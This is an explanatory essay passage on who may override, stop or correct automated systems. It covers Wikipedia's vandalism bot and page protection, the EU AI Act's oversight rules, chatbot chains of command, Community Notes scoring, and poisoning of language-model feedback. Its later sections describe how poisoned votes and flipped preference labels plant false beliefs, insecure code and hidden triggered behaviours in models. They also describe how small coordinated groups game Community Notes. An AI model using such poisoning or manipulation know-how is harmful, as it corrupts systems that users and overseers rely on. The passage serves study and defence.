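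The policy also forbids administrators from protecting a page to favour established editors in a valid content dispute. Outside the restricted topics, an editor with 500 edits can therefore edit more pages but has no greater say over their content.

Neither rank tests knowledge, and a person could reach the first with ten minor punctuation edits. The thresholds mainly make throwaway accounts take more effort. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, people who edit the English edition without logging in have used temporary accounts tied to a browser cookie since November 2025. Anyone who switches to another device or browser looks like a new person, which lets vandals escape a bad record but can also deprive honest editors of a good one. A waiting period would give the mushroom app similar protection against throwaway accounts, but it wouldn't show whether someone with an older account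 can recognise a death cap.

Some Wikipedia pages have a milder form of protection called pending changes, which Wikipedia's page on it describes as a way to keep vandalism out of public view while well-meaning newcomers go on editing. If a new user edits such a page, logged-in users see the result at once, but everyone else sees the last accepted version until a reviewer approves the change, typically within several hours. Edits by experienced (autoconfirmed) users normally appear immediately, but they also have to wait if the page already has an unreviewed change.

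The protection policy recommends semi-protection instead for busy articles and for plausible misinformation, which reviewers find hard to detect. A reviewer who knows nothing about fungi can remove an obscenity from the death cap article, but might approve a subtle error in the description of the stem. The mushroom app would receive mostly plausible corrections, so its reviewers would need to know the subject. Several hours is also too long to delay a correction to "poisonous" when someone is about to cook the mushroom.

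### ClueBot NG, a model that anyone can overrule

Wikipedia also has a learned model, ClueBot NG, that automatically reverts vandalism, usually within seconds. It is trained on past edits that people have classified as vandalism or constructive. According to its Wikipedia user page, *User:ClueBot NG*, the software counts how often each word appears in the two kinds of edit and turns the counts into a probability of vandalism. It does the same for two-word phrases. A neural network then combines these results with other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1.

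The bot's operators choose what share of constructive edits it may wrongly revert. The software then uses human-reviewed edits kept out of the training set to find the revert cutoff that catches the most vandalism within that limit. When an editor complained about the loss of good-faith edits, a developer replied on the bot's trial page, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), that such errors were essentially inevitable. The limit was then 0.25%, which he said was generally accepted in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism.

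The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and the bot now catches about 40% of vandalism instead of 55%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism. At the old setting, the bot would remove 275 of them and wrongly revert about 24 good edits. At the new setting, it would remove 200 and wrongly revert about 10. The change would lose 75 correct reverts to avoid about 14 wrong ones, which makes sense if the operators think losing a newcomer's edit does much more harm than vandalism that a person will soon clean up. The percentages come from the project, and the real error rate should be lower because the bot applies some final filters.

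One filter exempts experienced editors. If an editor is on a whitelist, or has made many edits and received few warnings, the bot leaves her edit alone even when the network classifies it as vandalism. Another filter normally stops the bot from reverting the same person on the same page more than once a day, so a novice whose edit it wrongly removed can redo the edit and overrule the bot for at least that day. Other people can still revert a vandal who does the same.

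Redoing an edit does not retrain the model. The novice can also report the mistake, and the maintainers then look for its cause and try to improve the bot. Most training labels come from volunteers who classify edits in a separate interface. At least two people review each edit used to measure the bot's accuracy, and the project publishes its reviewers' accuracy.

Being able to redo an edit may not help someone who doesn't know it's allowed. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, found that well-meaning newcomers increasingly had their first edits rejected and that fewer of them stayed. They considered automated tools one of the main causes. Their evidence is mostly correlational, but it suggests that rejecting a newcomer's edit can also lose the corrections that person would have made later, which the bot's error rate doesn't include.

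### Edit counts and WikiTrust

Wikipedians often use an editor's number of edits as a rough guide to her standing. The usual objection is that this measures activity rather than quality. A spelling fix, a new article and an act of vandalism each add one to the count, and an editor can raise her count by reverting other people's work without reading it.

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, instead credited an editor each time a reader opened a page containing a word she had written. The 0.1% of editors with the most edits earned 44% of these credits, so activity and influence were related overall. But only three of the ten editors with the most credits were among the 50 with the most edits. The credits don't measure accuracy either, because a word earns more credits on a popular page regardless of its quality.

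WikiTrust, a tool from the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried to measure quality by whether an edit survived. Adler and de Alfaro (2007) described the method in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*. Suppose the mycologist edits an article and other people edit it after her. Her edit's quality, judged from one of the later versions, is

quality = (d(old, later) − d(hers, later)) / d(old, hers),

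where d measures how much text someone would have to insert, delete or move to turn one version into the other. If her version differs from the old one by 10 words, and the later version differs from the old one by 12 and from hers by 4, the quality is (12 − 4)/10 = 0.8. If the next editor restores the old text, it is (0 − 10)/10 = −1. Good edits raised an author's reputation and reverted ones lowered it, and the change was larger when the later editor had a high reputation.

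Adler and de Alfaro applied a reputation system for authors to the whole Italian and French Wikipedias, about 5.6 million revisions. Changes by authors with low reputations were more likely than average to be undone later, and human judges more often found them poor. Their tool, WikiTrust, coloured text orange if few reputable authors had revised the passage around it. Wikipedia never based editing rights on WikiTrust, and the WikiTrust server eventually shut down.

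WikiTrust shares a weakness with every other score based on agreement. An expert who edits a disputed article loses reputation whenever her opponents revert her, and an error on a page nobody reads can remain for years without hurting its author's reputation.

### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

Another design gives everyone the same right to override but limits how much anyone can change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking participants to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model or their own judgment, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those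 who could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount.

The size of the limit hardly affected how many participants chose the model. In a second experiment, 47% chose it when they couldn't change it, and about 70% did when they could, whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than they were. This could have happened even if their adjustments didn't improve the model's predictions. With a limit of 2 percentiles, even the worst possible adjustments could raise the model's average error only from 17.5 to 19.5 percentiles.

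Later studies mostly support the main result. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) replicated it in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion*. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, but reported some trouble reproducing the effect. Both studies also let people influence what went into the algorithm, which did little or nothing to make them use it more, although letting people choose the training algorithm did help in Cheng and Chouldechova's study. People seem to care most about having some control over the algorithm's answer.

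These experiments are good evidence about what makes people willing to use a model, but much weaker evidence about how to collect knowledge from people, because the participants had no information that the model lacked. The stallholder who knows about the festival needs to raise her forecast from 100 boxes to 160, and a limit of 10 would leave her 50 short. A limit on the size of adjustments doesn't suit mushroom labels at all, because changing a label from "edible" to "poisonous" can't be done by a small amount.

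### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act settles part of this question for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit and policing. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. The provider must also help them understand the system's limits and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.

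For remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement applies only to acting on a match, so one officer can dismiss a match without asking a colleague.

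Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed them. The new start date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

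The EU AI Act gives the right to override to the person assigned to oversee a system, and requires that person to be competent. It doesn't define competence by a degree or a measured error rate. A court could probably comply by appointing its longest-serving judges as overseers, without checking how good their past overrides had been. Article 14 also barely addresses whether the model should learn from an override.

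### Why chatbots rank people by role

Developers of language models also assign authority mainly by role. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes a similar order of trust, though not a strict one, with Anthropic first, then "operators" (businesses that build on Claude), then users.

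If the mushroom app contained a chatbot, the mycologist would be a user like any hobbyist when she typed into it, but an operator if she wrote the hidden instructions that set it up. The main reason is probably that the software can detect whether a message came through the developer's channel or the user's, but can't check a degree. This prevents people from gaining authority by pretending to be experts, but it also gives a real expert no more authority than anyone else.

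The ranking sets whose instructions the model should follow, not who is right about a fact. An operator can forbid the chatbot from calling any wild mushroom edible, and a user can't lift the ban. But if the operator said that death caps are safe, the statement would still be false.

A user's expertise has some effect on what Claude will help with. In one example from Claude's constitution, a user asks about the maximum doses of a medicine, and Claude may answer more freely if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor. An operator can also tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupations, which shifts the job of checking credentials to a business that may be able to do it.

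Anthropic also wants Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions to be more cautious. For example, Claude should be suspicious if a message in the user's turn claims to come from the operator and permits swearing. If the message instead asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply without finding out who wrote it, because it would follow that request from any user.

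### Stopping a system and teaching it

The same reasoning supports separate rights for stopping a system and teaching it. If somebody wrongly withdraws a mushroom's "edible" label, a user misses a meal and the operator can restore the label the next morning. If somebody teaches the model a false rule about pale caps, the mistake affects every user, perhaps for months, and the developers have to find the bad corrections and retrain the model. An operator could therefore let almost anyone stop the app but only a few people teach it.

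The off-switch game was about when a machine should heed a press of the switch. Who should be able to press it depends on how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose a justified stop prevents 1,000 units of harm and a needless one causes 1. A person whose stops are justified one time in 500 still does more good than harm. If a needless stop causes 500 units of harm, more than a third of her stops must be justified for them to do more good than harm.

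The harm from a needless stop depends a lot on its scope. Suppose 10,000 users can each switch off the entire app, and each does so by mistake once in 10,000 days. On any given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them shuts it down by mistake. If each user can withdraw only one label, the system would lose about one label a day at the same error rate.

On Wikipedia, anyone can undo a single revert by ClueBot NG, but only administrators can switch off the whole bot, which they do by changing a page to "False". Other users have to report the fault on a noticeboard. Volunteers who aren't administrators can label edits for training, so stopping the bot is more restricted than helping to teach it. That seems sensible, because a public off switch would mostly attract vandals, who could remove the bot's protection from every article at once. A vandal who labels training edits has to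 get past the other reviewers and affects the bot only after retraining.

Stopping is sometimes dangerous. Train passengers can usually pull an emergency brake, but a burning train that stops in a tunnel may trap everyone in smoke. Some trains therefore let any passenger demand a stop but allow the driver, who knows where the train is, to delay braking until it is out of the tunnel.

Driverless taxis have had a cruder version of the same problem. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. This did little harm on an empty street, but the city's fire department was already complaining that stalled robotaxis got in its crews' way. The AI Act's stop button has to halt a system "in a safe state", which for a car might mean driving to the kerb first.

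Some systems cannot be stopped safely unless something else takes over. If software adjusts a patient's ventilator, a visitor who thinks it is malfunctioning should be able to call a nurse and perhaps return the machine to fixed settings, but not turn it off. Similarly, if a hospital used the mushroom app to help identify what a poisoned child had eaten, withdrawing the app's verdict could delay treatment. The app should then keep its verdict on the screen, mark it as disputed and call a toxicologist. The case for letting many people stop a system therefore holds when someone has prepared a safe fallback and each person can stop only a limited part of what the system does.

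### Is expert privilege unfair?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. His reply to anyone who claims authority on those grounds is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He also argues that an educated group may share unidentified biases, and that the harm from these could outweigh the benefit of its knowledge.

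Granting override rights only after 500 edits favours people with free time, and surveys have repeatedly found that most Wikipedia editors are men. In the mushroom app, experts who all learned from North American guides might reject every Finnish correction that calls *Lactarius rufus* edible. If the app then scored people's track records by how often they agreed with those experts, the Finns would have no right to object.

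But equal rights for editors can be unfair to everyone else. If a beginner changes the label on a photo of a mushroom and a user eats the mushroom as a result, the user bears the harm but had no say in whether beginners could change labels. Estlund's argument is about political authority, which people have to obey, whereas users can ignore an app. On questions such as which species a photo shows, giving the more accurate editor the final word protects users without treating anyone as a lesser person, provided every editor can take the same test.

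This reply works for identifying the species, but much less well for labelling it "edible", which is partly a matter of policy. A mycologist's accuracy doesn't give her a better claim than a Finnish picker to set that policy. The operator could let only editors with good track records change the species name, and let the people who pick and eat the mushrooms in each region vote on the rule for which species are labelled edible. The operator could also offer the identification test on the first day, so that a skilled newcomer doesn't have to make hundreds of trivial edits before anyone listens to him.

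## How does Community Notes weigh contributors who disagree politically?

If mushroom pickers simply voted on a labelling rule, the larger camp would always win. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X (formerly Twitter), tries to avoid this. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Twitter launched the program as Birdwatch in 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since started similar ones. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the program weighs contributors.

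### From a proposed note to a public one

Suppose a popular post claims that boiling makes death caps safe to eat. A contributor writes a note of a sentence or two saying this is false, with a link to a poison centre. At first only other contributors see the note, and they rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Its status stays at "Needs More Ratings" until the algorithm finds enough agreement to change it to Helpful or Not Helpful. If the note becomes Helpful, everyone sees it beneath the post. According to X's help page, the company's staff can't edit notes, though the post's author can request an additional review. No contributor can override a note's status, however good their record is.

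To join, a person needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can only rate notes. Their "rating impact" score rises when their rating of a note matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. At five points they can start writing notes. Twitter introduced this requirement for new contributors in September 2022. It soon extended the requirement to everyone because it had "increased average note quality so much", according to the announcement in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

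A second score, "writing impact", rises when other contributors find someone's notes helpful. Users can ask for a note on a post, and if enough do, X alerts the contributors with the highest writing impact, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), an earlier version of the same study. Someone who keeps writing notes that are rated Not Helpful loses points and may temporarily lose the ability to write them, according to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*.

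Contributors can also lose their say over other people's notes. According to a 2024 copy of the program's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, the algorithm doesn't count new raters until they have made at least ten ratings, and it filters out contributors whose helpfulness scores are too low. One of these scores is the share of a person's notes that became Helpful, minus five times the share that became Not Helpful. Anyone whose score is below zero is excluded from the second round of scoring. For example, an author with 20 notes, of which four became Helpful and one Not Helpful, scores 0.20 − 5 × 0.05 = −0.05 and is excluded. If five of the 20 had become Helpful, the score would be zero and the author would stay in.

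Being allowed to rate notes now matters more than being allowed to write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include X staff, proposed that people and language models both write notes but only people decide which ones to show. X opened the program to automated writers in July 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. These accounts can't rate notes, so human raters have more to review.

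### Separating quality from viewpoint

The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts each rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software looks for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. This technique, matrix factorization, became famous as a way to recommend films. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how Community Notes uses it to find agreement instead.

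The software infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings, without being told their politics, so people who like the same notes end up with viewpoints of the same sign. As with the trust values for comparisons, swapping plus and minus throughout would leave the predictions unchanged, but here that is harmless because the formula treats neither camp as right.

A note becomes Helpful only if its quality term is above a threshold of about 0.40. A toy case shows why one-sided support is rarely enough. In this case, the global average is 0.4, every rater is of average leniency, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Two notes each receive 20 ratings, 18 of them helpful.

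| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the plus camp | 18 helpful, 0 not | 9 helpful, 1 not |
| Ratings from the minus camp | 0 helpful, 2 not | 9 helpful, 1 not |
| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's quality | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shown to the public? | No | Yes |

The plus camp's average rating of note A is 1, which is 0.6 above the global average, so the note's quality plus its viewpoint must equal 0.6. The minus camp's average is 0, so quality minus viewpoint must equal −0.4. Quality is therefore 0.1 and viewpoint is 0.5, ignoring the penalty, which would shrink both slightly. Viewpoint accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 by which the plus camp's rating exceeds the global average. For note B, both camps' averages are 0.5 above the global average, so the viewpoint term is 0 and all the support counts as quality.

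In this example the formula effectively averages the two camps instead of the 20 people, so note A's two opponents count for as much as its 18 supporters. If those two had never rated the note, the remaining ratings would show only that quality and viewpoint add up to 0.6. With equal penalties on the two terms, the software would split the support evenly between them, giving a quality of at most 0.3, and the note would still fall short.

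### Equal influence for unequal raters

To estimate a note's quality, the core model takes each rating, subtracts the global average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term, and averages what is left. For note A, a supporter's remainder is 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, and an opponent's is 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that every rater has the same influence on this average. (Opponents in a lopsided group still matter more in another way, because their ratings determine how much of the support the viewpoint term absorbs.)

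So if a mycologist and someone who rates at random have the same viewpoint and leniency, they have equal influence over the note about death caps. X's filters may eventually remove the random rater, but the core model gives full weight to everyone who passes them.

A natural remedy, giving more weight to raters whose ratings the formula predicts well, would favor committed partisans, because they are very predictable. When Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights from real ratings, the weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was. The Dawid–Skene method would have a similar problem, because a contributor can agree with the consensus for political reasons without considering a note's quality.

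Another weakness is that the model treats new raters as politically neutral, because the penalty on large values keeps a rater's estimated viewpoint close to zero until they have submitted enough ratings. The program's phone check, six-month wait and ten-rating minimum make this harder to exploit with throwaway accounts.

### One extra number per rater

The method that Goyal and colleagues propose, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), changes one term of the formula:

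rating = global average + rater's leniency + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Sensitivity measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's quality after the effects of leniency and viewpoint are subtracted. If what remains of her ratings is on average 0.4 higher for a note of quality 0.4 than for a note of quality 0, her sensitivity is 1. If it is only 0.2 higher, her sensitivity is 0.5, and if she rates at random, it is 0. The more closely a person's past ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes, the more her next rating counts.

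The software fits the ordinary model, works out everyone's sensitivity from it, and fits the model again with those sensitivities. It repeats this five times. It pulls all sensitivities towards 1, so a newcomer starts with ordinary influence. It doesn't allow negative sensitivities, so at best it ignores a saboteur's ratings, whereas the trust values for comparisons could turn them into useful evidence.

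Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The median rater kept almost exactly their original influence. A rater at the 1st percentile had 0.48 times their original influence and one at the 99th had 1.45 times, a ratio of about three to one. This range is fairly narrow compared with the log-odds rule, under which the mycologist had more than five times a hobbyist's weight. A weaker pull towards 1 would widen the range, and the researchers say they chose a conservative setting.

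Sensitivity seems to be a stable trait, at least in people who rate a lot. Goyal and colleagues randomly split each rater's history in half and estimated a simple version of sensitivity from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among people with 20 to 50 ratings, the largest group. Estimates for this group are mostly noise, which is a good reason to keep their sensitivities close to 1.

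The main benefit of QS-MF is speed. It needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the original model to reach the same accuracy. It took about 30 ratings to match the original's accuracy at 40, and 96 to match its accuracy at 160. But nobody knows the true quality of a real note, so the researchers compared each model's early estimates with its own later ones. They acknowledge that a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would score well on this test. They also included only notes that eventually drew at least 200 ratings, and the saving could be different for notes that draw fewer.

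They therefore ran a second test on artificial ratings, where they had set the quality of every note. QS-MF's squared error was 26% lower than the original model's with 30% bad raters, and about 6% lower with none. These results are more convincing evidence about accuracy, but the artificial ratings came from nearly the same formula that QS-MF assumes, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real people.

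To test how QS-MF handles attacks, Goyal and colleagues added false ratings to the real data. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 contributors, all with real rating histories, and had each group rate down good notes from the opposite camp. QS-MF reduced the damage to the notes' scores by 8% to 39%, measured in squared distance. Squaring makes the reduction look larger, and the distance a typical score moved fell by 4% to 22%. Protection was weakest against the smallest groups, probably because each attacker in them added only about ten dishonest ratings to at least 50 ordinary ones, too few to reduce the attacker's sensitivity much.

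QS-MF is a proposal from three Stanford researchers, and there is no public sign that X has adopted it. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of another new way to aggregate ratings after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, according to a public comment on the website of the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

### How easily can a small group change the outcome?

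Blocking a good note seems easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes deserved to appear. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the ratings were about as sparse as they are on X, it held back more than 40% in every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. Some of these failures may have been near misses, since a note with a true quality of 0.41 and an estimated quality of 0.39 would count as wrongly held back.

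The researchers then added raters who rated down any note good enough to publish and rated the rest honestly. X's filter caught most of them while they were few. When they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether. By then so many good notes were failing that the dishonest ratings matched the official verdicts, so the filter could no longer detect the dishonest raters. In another version, bad raters targeted only notes from one side, and 5–20% of the raters were enough to suppress those notes.

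These percentages are far lower than the share of saboteurs needed to defeat the trust values for comparisons, which was about equal to the share of reliable editors. This is probably partly because a note needs a high score before anyone sees it, so a blocker only has to keep its score below 0.40. In the simulations, the bad raters hardly changed the share of unhelpful notes that got published. The 12% figure isn't a forecast for X, because that simulation had no political camps and its bad raters were chosen at random.

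Tow Center reporters found users on Telegram trying to push notes that X was already displaying back into the "Needs More Ratings" category, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors*.

Selvam and colleagues studied how a coordinated group can make a poor note appear to have support from people with different viewpoints. Using X's data up to January 2025, they examined notes with at least ten ratings and a quality score below the median. Up to 10.7% of these notes could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's quality score.

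The 10.7% figure applies only to the core formula. The study left out X's other defences, such as software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together, and a waiting period in which a note provisionally rated helpful collects more ratings. The calculation also stops when a note crosses the threshold, but a bad note that becomes public may attract honest raters who push it back down. The real risk on X is therefore probably lower, but the study doesn't show by how much.

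Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern on the team. They know the system well and have an interest in its reputation, though they published an unflattering result about it. The authors report developing and deploying mitigations in X's algorithm. They don't say whether Meta, which uses the same kind of core formula, has done anything similar.

### When both camps are wrong, or only one is right

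In the formula, "quality" means only the support for a note that raters' viewpoints don't explain. A note can score high because it is accurate, but also because it is inoffensive or repeats a mistake that both camps make. Suppose note B wrongly says that boiling makes death cap mushrooms safe, and the two raters who rejected it are the only mycologists among the 20. Its quality is still 0.5, so X publishes it, and the two mycologists lose rating impact because they disagreed with the outcome.

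The viewpoint term can't help the mycologists, because X's core model has only one viewpoint axis, which mostly reflects politics, and mycologists aren't a political group. More axes might help, but Goyal and colleagues warn that they could add noise, since a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of all notes. QS-MF wouldn't help either, because it would lower the mycologists' sensitivity if they kept disagreeing with everyone else, as happened to the mycologist whose colleagues shared a faulty field guide.

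Community Notes can also make the opposite mistake and hold back a true note because one camp dislikes it. The 18 people who supported note A may have been right on the facts, and the two who rejected it may have been wrong. The formula can't distinguish a factual error that one camp shares from a difference in values, so it treats both as differences in viewpoint.

Still, agreement between opponents is useful evidence. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people identified misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers, and a study that found people across the political spectrum trust displayed notes more than labels written by the platform. Rejecting notes that only one side likes probably improves the average note, but it also leaves most notes without a verdict. Of the 1.85 million notes in the data Selvam and colleagues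 used, 7.9% were Helpful, 4.0% Not Helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

Some of those unpublished notes were surely poor or unnecessary, but others were not. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never showed it to users, and another that found published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, usually after most of a post's viewers have seen it. The requirement is hardest to meet on divisive topics. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising content. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes became Helpful, and Poynter (2024) estimated that only about 13% of all notes were about the election.

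In a mushroom app, the formula would suit disputes about policy better than disputes about species. If Finnish and American pickers disagreed over how to describe *Lactarius rufus*, the quality term could pick out a warning that both groups find helpful, such as one that explains how to boil the mushroom first. But the operator would have to change what happens when the two groups can't agree. X shows no note in that case, and the same default in the app would leave a wrong "edible" on the screen until both groups objected to it.

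## How can training resist corrections made in bad faith?

A vandal who labels every death cap "edible" is fairly easy to catch because his labels conflict with almost everyone else's. A method that scores editors by how often they agree with others soon ignores his labels, or even learns to invert them.

A well-meaning editor can distort the result too. Suppose the mushroom app averages editors' ratings of a mushroom's danger on a scale from 0 to 10. A cautious hobbyist thinks the answer is 6, and she may be right, but she expects the others to say about 4, so she says 10 to pull the average up.

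In a coordinated campaign, many accounts send the same false correction. The accounts may belong to people who organised on a forum, or to one person with a script. Because they agree with one another, scoring contributors by agreement can give them more weight instead of less.

The hardest editor to catch is one who lies only about topics in which she has a stake. Suppose a woman who sells wild mushrooms labels 1,000 photos. She labels 950 of the 990 ordinary photos correctly but lies about the ten that show a species she sells. Her measured accuracy falls only from 96% to 95%, so the log-odds sum still gives each lie a weight of 2.94.

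### How much false feedback does an attack need?

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users worked together to make it post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume.

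Researchers have since tested whether ordinary users could change a language model for everyone, using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. (Honest votes can also make a model worse.) They mainly targeted Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They mixed 200 poisoned votes with 1,800 ordinary ones, trained the model on them, and then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement in a new conversation.

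Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial headlines, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the poisoned model's solutions contained the security flaw the attackers wanted. Its score on a short test of general ability barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score wouldn't have noticed the attack.

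The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. When 100 poisoned votes, which one person could cast in an afternoon, were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake headline 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned votes all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and don't counteract them.

The results have limits. Random guessing between two statements would give 50%, so 51% suggests that the model no longer recognised the animal as invented, but not that it firmly believed in it. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly returned to its old answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers repeated the false claims. The effect was also much weaker with direct preference optimization (DPO),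 a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, the effect was about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers. The experiments used open models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

Paid annotators usually can't write the answers they compare, but those acting in bad faith can pick the worse one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic threat, and shows how an attacker who has a set of false labels can produce the same reward function with fewer. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (500 in a dataset of 100,000) planted a hidden harmful behaviour, and flipping 0.3% of the labels (300 in the same dataset) was enough to manipulate a model.

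Some results are less alarming. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them. The attacker's aim probably explains part of the difference. Planting one false claim on a topic that nobody else rates takes little feedback, but changing a model's general behavior means outweighing honest feedback on many topics.

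Developers can't rely on a model's size to protect it from bad-faith corrections. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of 22 models and found that the larger ones were not always more resistant. The planted behaviour could also appear in response to trigger phrases that were not in the poisoned data.

### Can developers filter out the bad data?

Well-made poisoned examples look like ordinary training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each training example. In most configurations, they detected none of the poisoned examples, which were well written and on topic. The attack aimed to extract private data rather than spread false beliefs, but a filter for false corrections would face the same difficulty.

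*Best-of-Venom* (2024) also found detection ineffective against poisoned comparisons, but found that training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the damage. Usually, the same poisoned comparisons first train the language model to produce the attacker's text and then train the reward model to score it highly. With separate data, the reward model may give high scores to text that the language model rarely produces.

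Another approach is to limit the damage without trying to find the false labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much each comparison could shift training if somebody had flipped its label. The size of that shift depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the annotator picked. Their method discards the K comparisons with the largest possible shift, where K is the largest number of false labels the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

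Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons each have a possible effect of 1, the rest have 0.1, and an attacker can flip ten labels. If he flips the ten strongest, he moves the average by up to 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01. If the operator discards those ten first, the attacker can move it by only about 10 × 0.1/990 = 0.001. But the discarded labels may have been honest, and losing them also changes what the model learns. By the paper's formula, that loss could shift training by up to 0.011, slightly more than the original attack could, though the actual shift may be much smaller. Yang and colleagues found discarding most useful when the attacker concentrated on the strongest comparisons. The operator also has to guess K, and the mathematical guarantees cover only a simplified kind of model.

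Some manipulation involves no false data, so filtering out falsehoods won't stop it. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by letting visitors vote between two anonymous answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers someone who votes honestly but only asks questions in the language in which his favourite model does best. A competitor of the mushroom app could likewise make the app look worse than it is by sending only true corrections about the one genus the app handles badly. Every correction would pass a laboratory check, so the operator would have to compare the mix of topics in the corrections with the mix of photos people normally upload.

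### Why agreement can't reveal who is lying

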